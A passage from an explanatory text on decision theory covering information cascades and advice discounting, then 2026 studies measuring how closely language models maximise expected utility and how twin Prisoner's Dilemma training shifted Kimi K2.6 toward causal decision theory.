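This is an *information cascade*. Everybody from the third person on maximises their chance of being right by ignoring their own ball and following the first two. The result doesn't depend much on how people break ties. If the second person would have tossed a coin when the evidence was balanced, the third person's odds fall to 1.25 to 1, which still favours following.

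A cascade starts once the guesses that reveal the guesser's ball favour one urn by two. It picks the wrong urn one time in five, however many people take part. If everyone announced their ball instead of their guess, a large group would almost always find the right urn. It is therefore rational for each follower to defer to the earlier guesses, but the group then leaves most of its information unused.

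Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran this game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997) with groups of six students, paying $2 for each correct guess. Across two versions of the game, cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which the draws made one possible. So people often follow others when doing so maximises their expected payoff. But Georg Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) and found that when following others against their own information would have paid more on average, people did so less than half the time. They typically went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1.

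#### Discounting advice

People show the same reluctance when they get advice directly. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the dates of historical events, showed them somebody else's guess, and let them revise their own. People gave their own first guess roughly 70% of the weight and the advice 30%. They lowered their opinion of an adviser faster after bad advice than they raised it after good advice.

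If a person's guess and an adviser's guess are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is 50%. If a single guess has an average squared error of 1, an equal average of the two has an error of 0.5, and an average that puts 70% on the person's own guess and 30% on the adviser's has an error of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. People who discount advice this much therefore still get most of the possible reduction in error. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

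An observer can still describe these people as maximisers who have a low opinion of others. Suppose the third person at the urn thinks that each of the first two guessed at random half the time. Each of their guesses then favours urn A by only 7 to 5. Together with the third person's own *b*, the odds are 7/5 × 7/5 × 1/2 = 0.98 to 1, so it is slightly better to go with the ball. Weizsäcker's calculation used how often others had actually been right, so a low opinion of them would often have been mistaken. But the choices alone can't show whether people have mistaken beliefs about others or prefer to rely on themselves. An observer who only wants to predict the choices can use either description, as long as it allows for people deferring less than the evidence warrants.

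### Do language models maximise?

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely an agent's choices follow SEU, and tries the method on two 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It uses the same formula as for the mouse, with SEU in place of *EU*, and calls the parameter *α*. If two options differ in SEU by 0.05, an agent with an *α* of 20 picks the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with an *α* of 70 picks it 97% of the time. Unlike the score for the mouse, *α* doesn't require the observer to know the agent's goals, because a statistical model estimates the agent's beliefs, its utilities and *α* together from its choices.

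Each language model did two tasks. In one, it chose which insurance claim to send for investigation, and the outcome depended on how many of two investigators agreed that the claim needed it. In the other, it chose among gambles on urns, some with unknown contents, that paid between $0 and $3. Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five *temperatures*, a setting that makes a model's output more random when it is raised. If *α* measures what it should, one might expect it to fall as the temperature rises.

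| | Change in *α* per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that *α* falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, insurance** | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| **GPT-4o, urns** | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance** | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns** | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's *α* on the urns fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest. The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only slopes of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed one as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner therefore doesn't conclude that temperature affects the two models differently, and he warns against reading *α* as a general score for rationality.

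The beliefs and utilities are a bigger problem for judging whether these language models are maximisers. Helzner's simulations recover *α* well but leave the beliefs and utilities uncertain. In the language model tests, the statistical model can also assign almost any pattern of beliefs to the 30 claims or gambles. A language model that avoids urns with unknown contents, which SEU theory doesn't justify, could therefore get a high *α* if the statistical model assigns it pessimistic beliefs about those urns. The measurements also cover two steps, because each language model first wrote an assessment of every option and then chose among its own assessments.

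In the insurance task, the models had to predict other agents' judgements, which Helzner's method treats as uncertain events, much as Kadane and Larkey proposed for games. The models' choices seem to fit that treatment, but Helzner didn't compare it with a rival description, such as that the models copy what a typical investigator would say. The experiment can compare how reliably an agent maximises under different conditions, but can't show that maximising is the best description of the agent.

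### Training a model against its twin

In another 2026 experiment, researchers tested which decision theory a language model favours. They trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 disguised Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one, two stallholders at a fair each choose whether to hold their price or slash it. The researchers told the model that the other player was a copy of itself with the same instructions. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 (10 in some versions) and the cooperator got −1.

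For each dilemma, the model produced 16 answers. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the others in its group, and reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. If 90% of the answers in a large group cooperate, a cooperating answer scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, while a defecting one scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training therefore favours defection, even though a group that always defects scores 0 and a group that always cooperates scores 1. The scoring compares answers while holding the rest of the group fixed, which is also how causal decision theory (CDT) compares acts.

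Training also changed what the model said about decision theory in general:

- When asked for the correct decision theory, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT, in 1,000 samples.
- On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors, stag hunts or abstract principles.

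The result supports an earlier conjecture by Oesterheld and colleagues that such training could make language models favour CDT more broadly. But it comes from one model in an artificial setting that the researchers designed to produce the effect with few resources. They don't know how strong the effect would be in ordinary training, or how easily other training could reverse it. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 samples.

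Even a model's moves against a copy don't reveal its decision theory, because EDT's recommendation depends on how well the model knows its own chance of cooperating. Suppose the model and its copy have the same fixed probability of cooperating and decide by independent chance. A model that cooperates gets 1 if the copy cooperates and −1 if it defects, while a model that defects gets 2 or 0. If the model knows the probability exactly, its own move gives it no further evidence about the copy, and EDT recommends defecting. If it is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which, the copy is certain to make the same move, and EDT recommends cooperating. If it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, its estimate that the copy cooperates is 2/3 if it cooperates itself and 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 1/3 ×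 2 = 2/3, so EDT again recommends defecting. CDT recommends defecting in all three cases, so an observer who sees the model defect can't tell which of the two theories it follows.

The model's stated views don't give a simple answer either. After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 samples that it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, up from none before. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum whose users mostly favour cooperation in this case, recommends irrational behaviour there, the model said no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. In its written reasoning, it seemed to talk itself into agreeing with the forum. Someone who knew only which theory the trained model favoured would have predicted the wrong answer to the LessWrong question. Knowing whose opinion the question mentioned would have been more useful.
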